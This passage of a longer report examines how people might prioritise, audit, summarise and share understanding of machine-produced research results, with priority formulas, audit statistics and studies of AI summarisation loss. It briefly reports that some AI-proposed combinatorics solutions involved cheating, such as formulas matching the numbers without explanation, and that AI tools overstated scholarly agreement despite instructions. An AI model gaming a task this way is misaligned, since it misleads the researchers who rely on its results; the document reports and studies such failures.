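A crux also depends on what a person wants. The values of 100, 160 and 20 in the choice between options A and B depend on the person's preferences, and changing them changes which facts are worth learning. The chance that a baby's shoulders will get stuck matters differently to a woman who badly wants to avoid surgery than to one who doesn't mind it. For this reason, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors can use their expertise to identify the risks but are not entitled by it to decide which risks a patient should run.

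An AI could ask people about their goals before it picked the facts their decision hinges on, and for most medical decisions that may be enough. This is harder when people are still working out what to value, because what they learn can change their minds. Someone deciding whether to devote their life to mathematics cannot judge beforehand how much the relevant facts matter, since they may not care about a beautiful proof until they have understood one.

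In mathematics, understanding is often the goal, and hardly any practical decision depends on why the Riemann hypothesis is true. If mathematicians learned only what a decision depends on, they would skip the proof and nearly all of the results that OpenAI released in October. They therefore need another way to choose what to study for its lasting value.

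## Which machine-produced results should people study in depth?

People who cannot study every machine-produced result need a way to decide which ones to study first. The experts in a field have a fixed number of hours a year. If nobody plans how to use those hours, experts will probably spend them on results that are famous or easy to read.

### Four rules for results that nobody understands

Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap between verified findings and understood ones:

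1. Authors who report a result found by AI state whether anyone can explain why it holds.
2. Authors whose argument relies on a result that nobody understands say so.
3. Funders pay for the work of turning verified findings into understood ones, and institutions credit it as research.
4. This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that bear on which questions matter and what results mean for people.

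Labels take little effort to add, and other people can test them. If authors label a result as one they understand, a reviewer can ask them to explain it. Heidari and Mohseni trust such labels more than authors' reports of how they used AI, which nobody else can check.

When authors declare which unexplained results their work depends on, those results don't spread unnoticed. For example, readers who follow a three-page proof may think they understand why its conclusion holds, even if the proof uses a theorem that only a machine has proved. Software can trace every theorem a formal proof relies on, so authors could produce the declaration automatically. Heidari and Mohseni also want authors to separate the references they have read and understood from those they have only skimmed.

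Heidari and Mohseni concede that funding explanations of results that already work leaves less money for finding new ones. They would also let researchers skip the work of understanding in an emergency, if faster research would save many lives, provided that the people affected or their representatives approve this democratically, the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later study.

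### Benefit per hour

A finding can be dangerous to get wrong but useless for further research, or the reverse, so people need a way to weigh the criteria in the priority rule against one another. One way is to rank results by the expected benefit of each hour of study:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{pL + nv + g}{c}$$

Here p is the chance that study reveals a serious flaw, and L is the loss people avoid by finding it. The variable n is the number of other results that rest on this one, and v is what people gain for each of those results by understanding this one. The variable g is the value of understanding the result for its own sake or for deciding what to pursue next, and c is the hours of study, as before. The term pL is a value of information, like the value of learning a crux, while nv and g can be positive even for results that change no immediate decision.

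Suppose specialists have 300 hours and three results to choose from. All the figures are invented.

| Result | Expected benefit | Hours | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-dosing rule that hospitals already use | 2% × 50,000 = 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Lemma used in 400 other proofs | 400 × 3 = 1,200 | 200 | 6 |
| Proof of a famous conjecture | 15,000 | 5,000 | 3 |

The famous proof has by far the largest total benefit but ranks last in benefit per hour of study. The specialists would gain 2,200 points by spending their 300 hours on the dosing rule and the lemma, compared with about 900 for the same time on the famous proof, assuming its benefit builds up evenly.

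The value of studying a result probably doesn't build up evenly, because the main idea of a proof is often worth more than the last details. Suppose the first 100 hours on the famous proof would reveal its strategy, which alone is worth 3,000 points. Those hours yield 30 points each, so they should come first. The dosing rule comes next, which leaves 100 hours to start on the lemma. Ranking stages of study is therefore better than ranking whole results.

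These estimates are rough, and some are really judgments. Nobody can measure how much the famous proof is worth to mathematicians, who have to decide that for themselves. A ranking makes such judgments visible so that people can argue about them.

If only 1 percent of results deserve study in depth, ignoring the rest has the same effect as learning 100 times as fast. By the formula used for tutoring, people who can just keep up today could then study every deserving result for another 12.6 years if output grows 1.5-fold a year, 3.4 years if it grows 4-fold and 17 months if it grows 25-fold. After that, they would have to keep raising the standard for what deserves study. They could keep up for longer if important results multiply more slowly than minor ones, which seems likely.

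### Assurance from random audits

The main reason to study the dosing rule is that it might be wrong. Assurance, meaning well-founded confidence that a result is correct, takes people less time than understanding, because they can get it for many results by checking only a sample.

Suppose auditors choose 300 results at random, check each one fully and find no errors. If 1 percent of all the results were wrong, the chance of such a clean audit would be

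$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

The auditors can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. This calculation doesn't depend on the total number of results. If each check takes ten hours, an annual audit takes 3,000 hours, or the study time of six specialists, whether machines produce 10,000 results a year or 10 million. Understanding every result would take 1,000 times as many hours in the larger case, so people can keep up with auditing even if they can't keep up with understanding every result.

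An audit of n results that finds no errors shows that the error rate is below about 3/n, so lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 checks with no errors. A single error among 300 results would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

Formal proofs make each check shorter because people only have to check the formal statement. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* measures how much reading this takes for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The statements and their definitions made up only 0.263 percent of the released Lean code, but they included 218 new definitions that only a specialist could judge. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that can reduce the reading further by picking out the definitions that can change what a chosen theorem means. Across six projects, the tool cut the number of items to review by 27 to 99 percent, and it helped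 least in a cryptography project that consisted mostly of definitions.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* argues that experts will fall behind because machines can produce certified claims faster than a fixed number of readers can audit them. This follows if every claim needs its own audit. Auditing a sample can show how reliable the claims are on average, but even a 99 percent accuracy rate would not settle a dispute about a particular claim. For example, four weeks after the August release, mathematicians were still arguing over a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, whose formal statement is only 223 lines long.

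### What a clean audit can miss

A random audit is unlikely to catch a rare but disastrous result. If one result in a million would cause great harm, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03 percent chance of including one. People therefore have to identify the results whose failure would be disastrous and check all of them, as Heidari and Mohseni's priority rule implies.

Averages can also hide large differences between kinds of results. GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted hundreds of thousands of crystals that should be stable, meaning they would not lower their energy by breaking up into other compounds. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, examined 139,541 of them whose stability Google DeepMind had recalculated with another method. The new method classed about 13 percent as unstable,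 but the figure ranged from 4.0 percent for one group of metal compounds to 30.7 percent for one group of oxides. Neither method is certain to be right, so a disagreement doesn't show that the original prediction was wrong. Still, a laboratory that works on oxides would learn little from the average. Aduru's main analysis uses 40 chemical groups, and auditing 300 materials in each would take 12,000 checks. That is a lot of work, but the number of checks would stay the same if GNoME predicted more materials in those groups.

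The most serious weakness is that auditors may overlook the same flaws as the original checkers. If they miss half of all errors, a clean audit of 300 results shows only that the error rate is below 2 percent. If everyone misreads a claim in the same way, the audit will not detect the error. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, warn that such a claim "will look clean" and recommend that a person or a different AI model repeat part of each audit.

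Eigner and colleagues also suggest that people focus on claims that have more than one meaning or on which automatic checks disagree. In a test, they gave their software the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x of at least 0, is 0.37. The largest value is 1/e, or about 0.368, so the claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. The software tested both readings and left the choice to a person. They tried the method on only two claims, so they don't know how much time it would save.

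Checking the most suspicious results first helps, but it still misses many problems. Aduru tested ways of choosing 20 percent of GNoME's materials to recalculate. A random choice would catch about 20 percent of the disagreements. Choosing materials that were only narrowly stable caught 40.4 percent, and also considering their chemistry raised this to 45.8 percent. Even then, more than half the disagreements were among the 80 percent of materials left unchecked.

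A field could combine these methods. Computers would check every result, experts would audit a random sample and all the dangerous results, and people would study in depth only the results at the top of the ranking.

### Willing specialists in mathematics

Mathematicians have begun to work out who should study machine proofs. In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) collected 29 open problems about counting patterns and gave them to OpenAI, whose internal models proposed solutions to 21. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten genuine. At least four others involved some form of cheating, such as a rule that reproduces the right numbers but gives no explanation of where they come from. The genuine solutions were so poorly written that they needed substantial work.

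Cainelli and colleagues cannot digest all the solutions themselves, so they plan to share them with interested researchers. Each group would announce which result it will study, to avoid duplicating work. It would then publish a readable paper on the result and present it at conferences. Other mathematicians would wait for the paper and presentations before building on the result. Cainelli and colleagues fear that people will otherwise pile "poorly understood papers on top of one another".

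This arrangement sends results to people who want to understand them and are likely to do it well. It leaves out results that interest nobody, which may include lemmas that hundreds of other proofs use. Tao had already found that many machine proofs on problem websites were waiting for an expert to volunteer.

Another approach is to find a willing reader for a result before the machine starts working on it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, used AI to solve five problems about Banach spaces, which often have infinitely many dimensions. Other specialists had proposed four of the problems, so at least one person was waiting for each of those solutions. Acuaviva and Acuaviva kept to this field because they could check the proofs themselves, but checking was still one of the main bottlenecks. When the AI found two different proofs of one theorem, they checked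 one fully and posted the other online without a full check.

A specialist can also study only part of a long proof. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, recommends rederiving a manageable piece of a machine proof by familiar methods. This can give physicists some insight into why a result is true.

Cosme Llópez proposes software to help a research group decide what deserves its attention. People and AI agents would discuss results in one place, where each result has a permanent address and disagreements between agents stay visible. In an early prototype, a person has to approve everything that agents add to the group's library. Cosme Llópez expects this step to become a bottleneck but doesn't yet know which results a group could safely leave to agents.

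### Databases that people consult on demand

In materials science and biology, machines have already made far more predictions than people can study. People mostly wait to study a prediction until someone needs it.

Google DeepMind (2023) offered researchers 380,000 materials predicted by its GNoME system and reported that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the system's structures. By Aduru's count, the public list has since grown to 554,054 entries. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared the list with a catalogue of known crystals and found 17 that experimenters had recently made. Even if none of the 17 were among the original 736, laboratories would have made only about one entry in 700, though these counts may miss some.

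Further attempts to make predicted materials have shown how unreliable such lists can be. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds from three other large databases. Only six formed a structure that a database had predicted, and two of those were already known. In ten more, atoms that should have occupied separate positions were mixed together, or the experiment could not show that they were separate.

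Robots can speed up experiments, but people still have to judge what the robots have made. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, originally reported making 41 new compounds in 58 attempts. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In a correction, A-Lab's researchers revised the count to 36 of 57. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that "new" now means only that a compound was new to the platform that made the predictions.

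Human expertise may greatly improve the choice of experiments. Di Gianluca and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier project in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as expected. The researchers on that project had kept to one chemical family, where chemists already had good intuitions about which compounds would be stable. If those intuitions explain the difference, people who stop studying a field in depth will also get worse at choosing what to study.

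Biologists can consult an even larger database, built with AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 predicted structures. Researchers have determined only hundreds of thousands by experiment. EMBL reports that more than three million people have used the database. Even if each had studied a different protein, they would have covered little more than 1 percent of it.

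Hardly anyone thinks people need to work through the other 99 percent of entries. A biologist who works on a protein can look it up by name, check AlphaFold's confidence score for each part of the predicted shape, and test the parts that matter. Waiting until someone needs an entry also avoids wasted effort, since the database's managers removed over 39 million entries between versions 4 and 6 as they updated its list of proteins.

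Waiting to study a result until someone needs it works best when the results in a collection are similar and people know what to look for. Someone who understands how AlphaFold's predictions can fail is prepared to use any of them. Proofs vary much more, and a mathematician can't search for an idea they don't know exists, even though it might be the most valuable one in the collection.

### Papers ignored for decades

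Any ranking depends on judging importance early, and scientists have often judged it badly. In "Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science" (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues analysed the citations of more than 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citation count in its first year to the count in its most-cited year, then measured how far its actual citations fell below the line. A paper gets a high score if nobody cited it for decades before it suddenly became popular. They found no clear boundary between such papers and ordinary ones, so delayed recognition is not limited to a few rare cases.

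One example is the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete. Its citations rose sharply only in the 1990s, when physicists began using the effect it described to process information. In 1940, a ranking by benefit per hour would probably have placed the paper low, since few other results depended on it and nothing practical would have failed if it had been wrong.

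Triage only postpones study, so people can return to a neglected result once someone finds a use for it. AI systems could search old results for new uses much more thoroughly than people can. But the Einstein paper had authors who understood it from the start and could explain it to others. A neglected machine proof may have no one who understands it, and by the time it becomes useful, fewer people may know the field well enough to learn it.

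Experts would therefore be sensible to reserve perhaps a tenth of their hours for results chosen at random. An audit already includes a random sample, so auditors could also note which results in it seem surprisingly interesting. If they often found valuable results near the bottom of the ranking, that would show the ranking was poor. Random selection would also expose experts to work that the ranking would hide from them, though it would not reveal importance that nobody can see yet.

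### AI filters and prestige

People cannot rank millions of results without help, so AI systems would do most of the sorting, and they may do some of it very well. Cainelli and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to judge 102 test solutions, half of which hid some form of cheating, and it classified each one correctly in under 14 seconds. Filters do worse in materials science. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models that predict which materials a laboratory can make and found them generally too optimistic (*Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*). Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) used a better filter to pick 16 targets and made seven of them in three days (*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*), but according to Di Gianluca and colleagues, other researchers had already reported six of the seven.

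Even an accurate filter could set the human agenda, because people would rarely see what it rejected. Heidari and Mohseni cite evidence that scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics, and they warn that the range of questions will shrink if every researcher asks the same system what to pursue. A more capable system might correct this by varying its suggestions. Heidari and Mohseni also raise an objection that would apply even to a perfect filter. If an AI could predict an election result with certainty, people would still need to vote, because the result gets its authority from their choice. They argue that research priorities likewise get their authority from people deliberating about them.

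People don't have to rank every result themselves. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI propose priorities as long as people set the standards, can state their reasons for accepting a proposal, and have real power to reject it. In the ranking formula, an AI could estimate the chance that a result is flawed and the hours needed to study it, while people decide how much understanding it is worth. People could also compare rankings from several systems and inspect a random sample of the rejected results. This takes far less time than studying the results, but people who have stopped studying a field may not know enough to set good standards for it.

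Prestige can distort the ranking even without AI. Specialists choose much of their own work, and explaining a famous proof will usually help a career more than explaining an obscure lemma, even if hundreds of other proofs use the lemma. Databases also favour well-known subjects. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* reports that a recent expansion concentrated on 20 of the most studied species and on proteins important to human health. That choice will help many people now, but it also increases the advantage that the best-studied species already have in being easier to study.

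Fame is a somewhat useful guide. A problem often becomes famous because many other results depend on it, and a well-known proof attracts enough readers for them to question one another. But volunteers have little reason to follow the ranking when it favors an obscure result over a famous one. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* recommends making it a named job to check formal statements, with credit and, where possible, pay. Funders could do the same for explaining results, and offer the most for work that ranks high but brings little recognition. In the invented example, an hour on the lemma is worth twice as much as an average hour on the famous proof, but without pay or credit few specialists are likely to choose the lemma.

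## What is lost when AI summarises in layers?

People who study only the results at the top of a ranking still need some idea of what the rest contain. AI systems can summarise those, but a large field soon has more summaries than anyone can read. Suppose machines produce 100,000 papers a year and an AI writes a 500-word page about each. At 240 words a minute, a person would need nearly 3,500 hours to read the pages. The AI could then merge them 20 at a time, and keep merging the results, until a single page covered the whole field, which would take five layers of summaries, counting the original pages as the first.

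Layered summaries are attractive because reading time hardly depends on how many papers they cover. The top page takes about two minutes to read whether it covers 100,000 papers or two million, because a 20-fold increase adds only one layer. If output quadrupled every year, the AI would need another layer about every two years, but each new layer could lose more information.

### Trees and running summaries

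Wu, Ouyang and colleagues summarised whole novels with a model that could take in only about 2,000 tokens at once (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). The model summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, until only one summary was left. People could rate its work quickly without reading the whole book. Its summaries were sensible but often left out important details, and only about 5 percent matched the quality of human-written ones.

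*BooookScore* (2023) calls this method hierarchical merging and compares it with incremental updating, in which the model reads a document piece by piece and revises one running summary. AI agents also use running summaries. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, Claude Code and similar systems replace the history of their work with a summary, and later build the next summary on that one.

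If a document has 100 pieces, a running summary rewrites the material from the first piece up to 99 further times and the material from the last piece not at all. A tree that merges 20 summaries at a time puts every piece through the same three layers of summarising.

### What a later layer cannot restore

If one trial tests a drug on adults of every age and another tests it only on adults under 50, an AI may summarise both as "the drug lowered blood pressure in adults". A reader who has only that summary cannot tell which trial it describes. *KVMem* (2026) likewise points out that when two different histories of an AI agent have the same summary, nothing in the summary can distinguish them. The general rule, which information theorists call the data-processing inequality, is that processing a summary cannot add information about the original.

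*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) notes that a detail missing from a running summary is lost for good unless the system sees it again. Nobody can work out a trial's age limit from a summary that omits it, although an astronomer can work out a planet's position from the law of gravitation. A later layer can only guess the age limit or look it up.

Even a perfect explainer would lose some information, because each paper gets so little space. In the example, a paper gets 500 words in the first layer, an average of 25 in the second and about one in the third. The explainer would choose the best possible words and answer any question from the original papers, but readers would have to know what to ask, and the choice of words would still influence them. Readers of the top page also couldn't explain or defend the 100,000 results it summarises. Layered summaries can help people decide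 what to study, but they do little to raise the share of results that people understand.

### How losses compound

If each layer keeps a given caveat 90 percent of the time, the chance that the caveat survives five layers is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

If ten caveats matter and each survives independently of the others, the chance that all ten reach the top is

$$\left(0.9^5\right)^{10} = 0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

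or about 0.5 percent. For a 90 percent chance of keeping all ten, each layer would have to keep each caveat 99.8 percent of the time. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives the same pattern for chains of AI agents: the signal shrinks by a constant factor at each step, unless a step brings in new evidence.

Real losses are not independent. An AI that skips a paper's limitations section loses all the caveats in it at once. If the ten caveats always survived or disappeared together, all ten would reach the top 59 percent of the time, not 0.5 percent. But all ten would also disappear 41 percent of the time, compared with about once in 7,500 cases if the losses were independent.

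The rate of loss also slows from layer to layer, because the details that survive one summary tend to be the kind the model keeps. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article along a chain of 100 AI agents and told each to share the important parts with the next. They repeated this 100 times. Of the article's 26 facts, an average of 8.8 survived to the end, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. If the early rate of loss had continued, an average of about 0.1 facts would have remained.

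### Omission, invention and shifted emphasis

A summary can omit something, add something that isn't in the source, or make a finding seem stronger or more important than it is. Good models now seldom invent things when given the paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about cancer papers with those of experts. It counted 67 omissions by GPT-5 and 68 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no inventions or distortions by either. Both models also added dozens of correct points that the experts hadn't mentioned. Most omissions were minor, except on questions about methods, where the models often failed to consider the sample size, the country or possible errors in the paper.

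Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains lost similar material. Hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared, while names and places tended to survive. When the researchers asked a final agent to rewrite the message for a human reader, the agent restored almost none of what was lost. People who read text from the end of the chains found it more credible and polished than the original, but remembered fewer facts.

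A shift in emphasis is harder to notice, because every sentence may have some support in the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals. They looked for conclusions that dropped limits on whom a finding applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice. For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them.

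Twenty of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. When some of the models summarised full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in summaries by human experts. Most of the newer models in this study overgeneralised more than the older ones, so the much better models released since then won't necessarily overgeneralise less.

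An AI that builds its first layer of summaries from abstracts may start with findings that are already overstated. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section.

More recently, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested AI on a whole literature in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* They gave three AI tools 102 papers that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5, and the team compared their work with an earlier published review of the same papers, led by Schultz. All three tools recognised the 18 papers that discussed the plume in any depth, but they also classed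 between 40 and 79 percent of the 84 passing mentions as substantial.

Each tool then wrote a synthesis, which two experts judged without knowing which tool had written it. They found the syntheses largely accurate. But all three tools overstated how far the papers agreed, even though they had been told not to describe anything as a consensus unless the papers demonstrated it. One synthesis repeated a mistake from several of the papers by describing the plume as moist, when it was originally defined as dry. An AI that summarised these syntheses would have no sign that the agreement was exaggerated or the description wrong.

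### Passing text from one AI to another

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models play a version of the game of telephone, translating texts out of English and back 100 times. One text began with a lorry driver being fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the text said that a bus had been fined. After 100, it said that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock. Translation through French caused much less distortion.

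Stronger models also damage documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to make a series of edits and undo each one. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again. A perfect model would return the original document. Rare failures that each spoiled at least a tenth of a document caused about 80 percent of the damage. Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, and the best ones mostly by altering it, which a reader is probably less likely to notice.

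Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found much smaller losses. Each agent in the chains received a short brief containing 12 facts and had to pass on the whole brief.

| Study | Task at each step | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, strong model | Pass on everything | 6 | At least 97% of facts kept |
| Zeng, small model | Pass on everything | 6 | 61–82% of facts kept |
| Laban and colleagues, three best models | Make or undo an edit | 20 | 72–81% match with the original |
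| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Pass on the important parts | 100 | 34% of facts kept |

A strong model can therefore copy facts almost perfectly when that is all it has to do. Much of the loss in the longer chains probably came from having to decide what was important, which any summariser must do. Faithful copying also preserves errors. When Zeng planted a wrong name partway along the small model's chains, it survived to the end in 83 to 100 percent of them.

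Models are improving quickly at this kind of work. In the editing test, GPT-4o scored 15 percent after 20 steps, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 72 percent. But a good score after one or two steps doesn't reliably predict later scores. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at about 91 percent, but GPT-5 finished at 48 percent and Kimi K2.5 at 64 percent.

None of these chains had to merge thousands of documents into one page. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) notes that recent studies of what agents' summaries omit have mostly tested a single round of compression. Tests of very short summaries suggest that they preserve the topic well. *SciZoom* (2026) found that a one-line summary, about 600 times shorter than the paper, was enough to pick out the paper's own abstract from a collection 81 percent of the time, but a summary can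 identify a paper without including any of its caveats.

A summary needs both enough space and a capable model to keep details. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, tested how many questions about a long passage a reader could answer from summaries of different lengths. Small models' summaries were roughly as useful as large models' below about 300 words, but the small models made little use of the extra space above about 500 words.

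### How the IPCC summarises climate science

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), people write summaries in layers. For its sixth assessment, three working groups wrote reports that together run to thousands of pages and cite roughly 66,000 references. Each report has a technical summary and a shorter summary for policymakers. The IPCC then combined the three reports and several special reports into a 95-page synthesis report with its own 36-page summary for policymakers (Bose and Bomzan, 2023, *Contentious issues during IPCC’s Synthesis Report approval*). That final summary has one page for about every 1,800 references in the working group reports.

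People check each layer of an IPCC report far more thoroughly than anyone checks an AI's running summary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes three rounds of review by experts and governments, after which governments approve the policymaker summary line by line. They approve the longer synthesis report section by section, as the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains. The final session in March 2023 lasted a week and overran by more than 48 hours.

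Governments sometimes remove statements from the summaries for political reasons. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted the summary from that session to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line didn't appear. Such cuts matter because the policymaker summaries are the IPCC's most widely circulated products, according to *The Politics of Approval*.

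Overall, though, review and approval add more than they remove. *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries* found that recent summaries grew by 17 to 53 percent during the process. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports that most of the eight summaries in the study became clearer and gained examples, despite a few large deletions of politically sensitive material. The study compared drafts of each summary, so it doesn't measure what the scientists left out when they condensed the full reports.

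When the IPCC summarises its reports, governments delete prominent statements they cannot agree on, whereas AI agents summarising in layers tend to drop hedges and sources. The IPCC preserves hedges and sources by giving its main findings a confidence level and a reference to the section of the longer report that supports them. Delegates with opposing interests also check every line. But spending a week negotiating 36 pages is practical only because the IPCC does it once every several years. People could not do the same for thousands of fields whose results multiply every year.

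### Remedies

**Links to sources.** Wu and colleagues point out that a reader with access to the whole tree can trace a fact in the top summary back to the original text. In the earlier example, that means spending about ten minutes reading one page per layer, then reading the paper. To test how reliable such links are, Al Kalbani and colleagues had each tool supply a quotation and page number for each paper, then checked them with a script. Codex supplied 100 quotations, all word for word and on the right page. Claude Code's 101 quotations were all genuine, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM altered the wording of seven quotations and gave the wrong page for more than half of its accurate ones.

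Links like these make invented claims easy to catch. They help much less with omissions, because a missing caveat has no link to check, and they didn't stop the tools from exaggerating agreement.

**Returning to the source.** An AI can also consult the original text each time it writes a new layer. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) describes a method that passes relevant passages from the document to later layers along with the summaries. Those layers can then restore details that earlier summaries dropped, but only from the passages the AI selects. *ConCise* (2026) avoids repeated loss by adding each new conclusion to a list and never rewriting the old ones. However, the list grows with the amount of material, so this method gives up the main advantage of layers.

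Better instructions and training can reduce these losses. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies backfired, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. More specific instructions worked better in Zeng's experiment, where a strong model lost nothing in six steps when told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. Making a model's word choice as predictable as possible cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent in Peters and Chin-Yee's study and reduced distortion in the translation chains. Jeong and colleagues trained a model to keep whatever would help answer later questions, and its running summaries of scientific papers were better than those from other methods. This kind of training works best when developers can predict the questions.

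**Parallel summaries.** If one five-layer summary loses a given caveat 41 percent of the time, two independent ones would both lose it only 17 percent of the time, and three only 7 percent. AI systems are seldom that independent. Al Kalbani and colleagues also had five tools search for the 102 papers. The best named 42, and together they named 57. If their failures had been independent, they would have named about 78. Some of the overlap in what they missed came from obstacles such as paywalls, since two of the tools found 82 and 79 papers once they could log in to a university library. Parallel summaries are most useful where they disagree, because they can share the same error. All three tools that wrote syntheses overstated agreement, so comparing them would have falsely reassured a reader.

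Ghafouri and Ferrara found that texts with different degrees of certainty drifted towards the same moderate confidence, so a tentative finding and a well-established one would sound alike. One remedy is to record confidence, sample size and number of studies in fields separate from the prose. Zeng's small model lost a fifth of the facts when it first put them into fixed fields, but only another 4.7 percentage points over the next five steps, compared with 21.8 points in free prose. This supports using fields, although Zeng didn't test confidence ratings. An AI would also have to combine the ratings correctly at each layer. If a conclusion depends on five independent findings all being true, and each is 90 percent likely, the conclusion is only 59 percent likely.

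Auditors could do random drill-downs, in which they pick claims at random from the top-level summary and trace each one back to the papers. As with random audits of results, the work would barely grow with output. Tracing claims would catch inventions and exaggerations but not omissions, because every trace starts from a claim that reached the summary. To find omissions, auditors would have to pick papers at random, ask a specialist which caveat matters most in each, and check whether the higher-level conclusions account for it. Al Kalbani and colleagues' checks come closest to testing this, but they covered a single layer and a literature small enough for people to have read in full.

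## Can understanding be spread across many specialists?

Nobody has ever understood all of science, so scientists have relied on one another. They could divide up machine output in the same way. Each specialist would study a small part in depth, and the community as a whole would understand more than any one member.

### Relying on other people's knowledge

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, as long as you have good reason to think that someone else does. Hardwig believed that relativity was correct even though he had struggled with first-year calculus. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so he concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

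Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, about particles with a property called charm. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took another 50. The physicists then split into five groups to examine about 2.5 million photographs and found 47 charm events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it.

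Hardwig offers two accounts of who knows such a result. Either a person can know something without having the evidence or even fully understanding it, or only the community as a whole knows it. On both accounts, the chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. If a machine proves a theorem and nobody studies the proof, the chain ends at a computer. That may be enough to trust that the theorem is true, since a proof checker makes fewer mistakes than a person, but nobody along the chain can explain why it is true.

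### When a group understands something

In *Group Understanding*, the philosopher Kenneth Boyd asks what it takes for a group to understand something, as opposed to knowing it. Boyd argues that a group can fail to understand something even when most of its members understand it. He gives the example of two historians, one who blames the fall of Rome on invasions and one who blames it on corruption. In the example, either cause would have been enough, so each historian is partly right. But they can't agree on an explanation to give anyone else, so as a group they don't understand why Rome fell.

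A group can also understand something that none of its members fully grasps. Boyd imagines a garage whose mechanics specialise in engines, brakes or wheel alignment. A car comes in with an odd noise caused by its brakes and alignment together. Because the mechanics talk to one another, they can find the cause, explain it to the owner and recognise similar problems later. At a rival garage, equally skilled mechanics distrust each other and work separately. They may stop the noise without finding its cause.

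Boyd concludes that a group grasps a claim if it meets two conditions. The claim and the reasons for it must be present somewhere in the group, and the members must rely on one another, each aware that they are contributing to a shared goal they could not reach alone. This reliance can also be between whole teams, as in a large laboratory. By this standard, 100 specialists who each read 2,500 pages of the Riemann proof and never spoke would not understand it as a group.

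### What sharing the work does to the numbers

Spreading results across specialists cannot raise the share understood above what the original formula gives, because the formula already assumes that no two people study the same result. In practice, people overlap and have to explain things to one another. If m people study each result and specialists spend a fraction q of their study time on such explanations, the share becomes

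$$S = \min\left(1,\ \frac{N \times h \times (1-q)}{R \times c \times m}\right)$$

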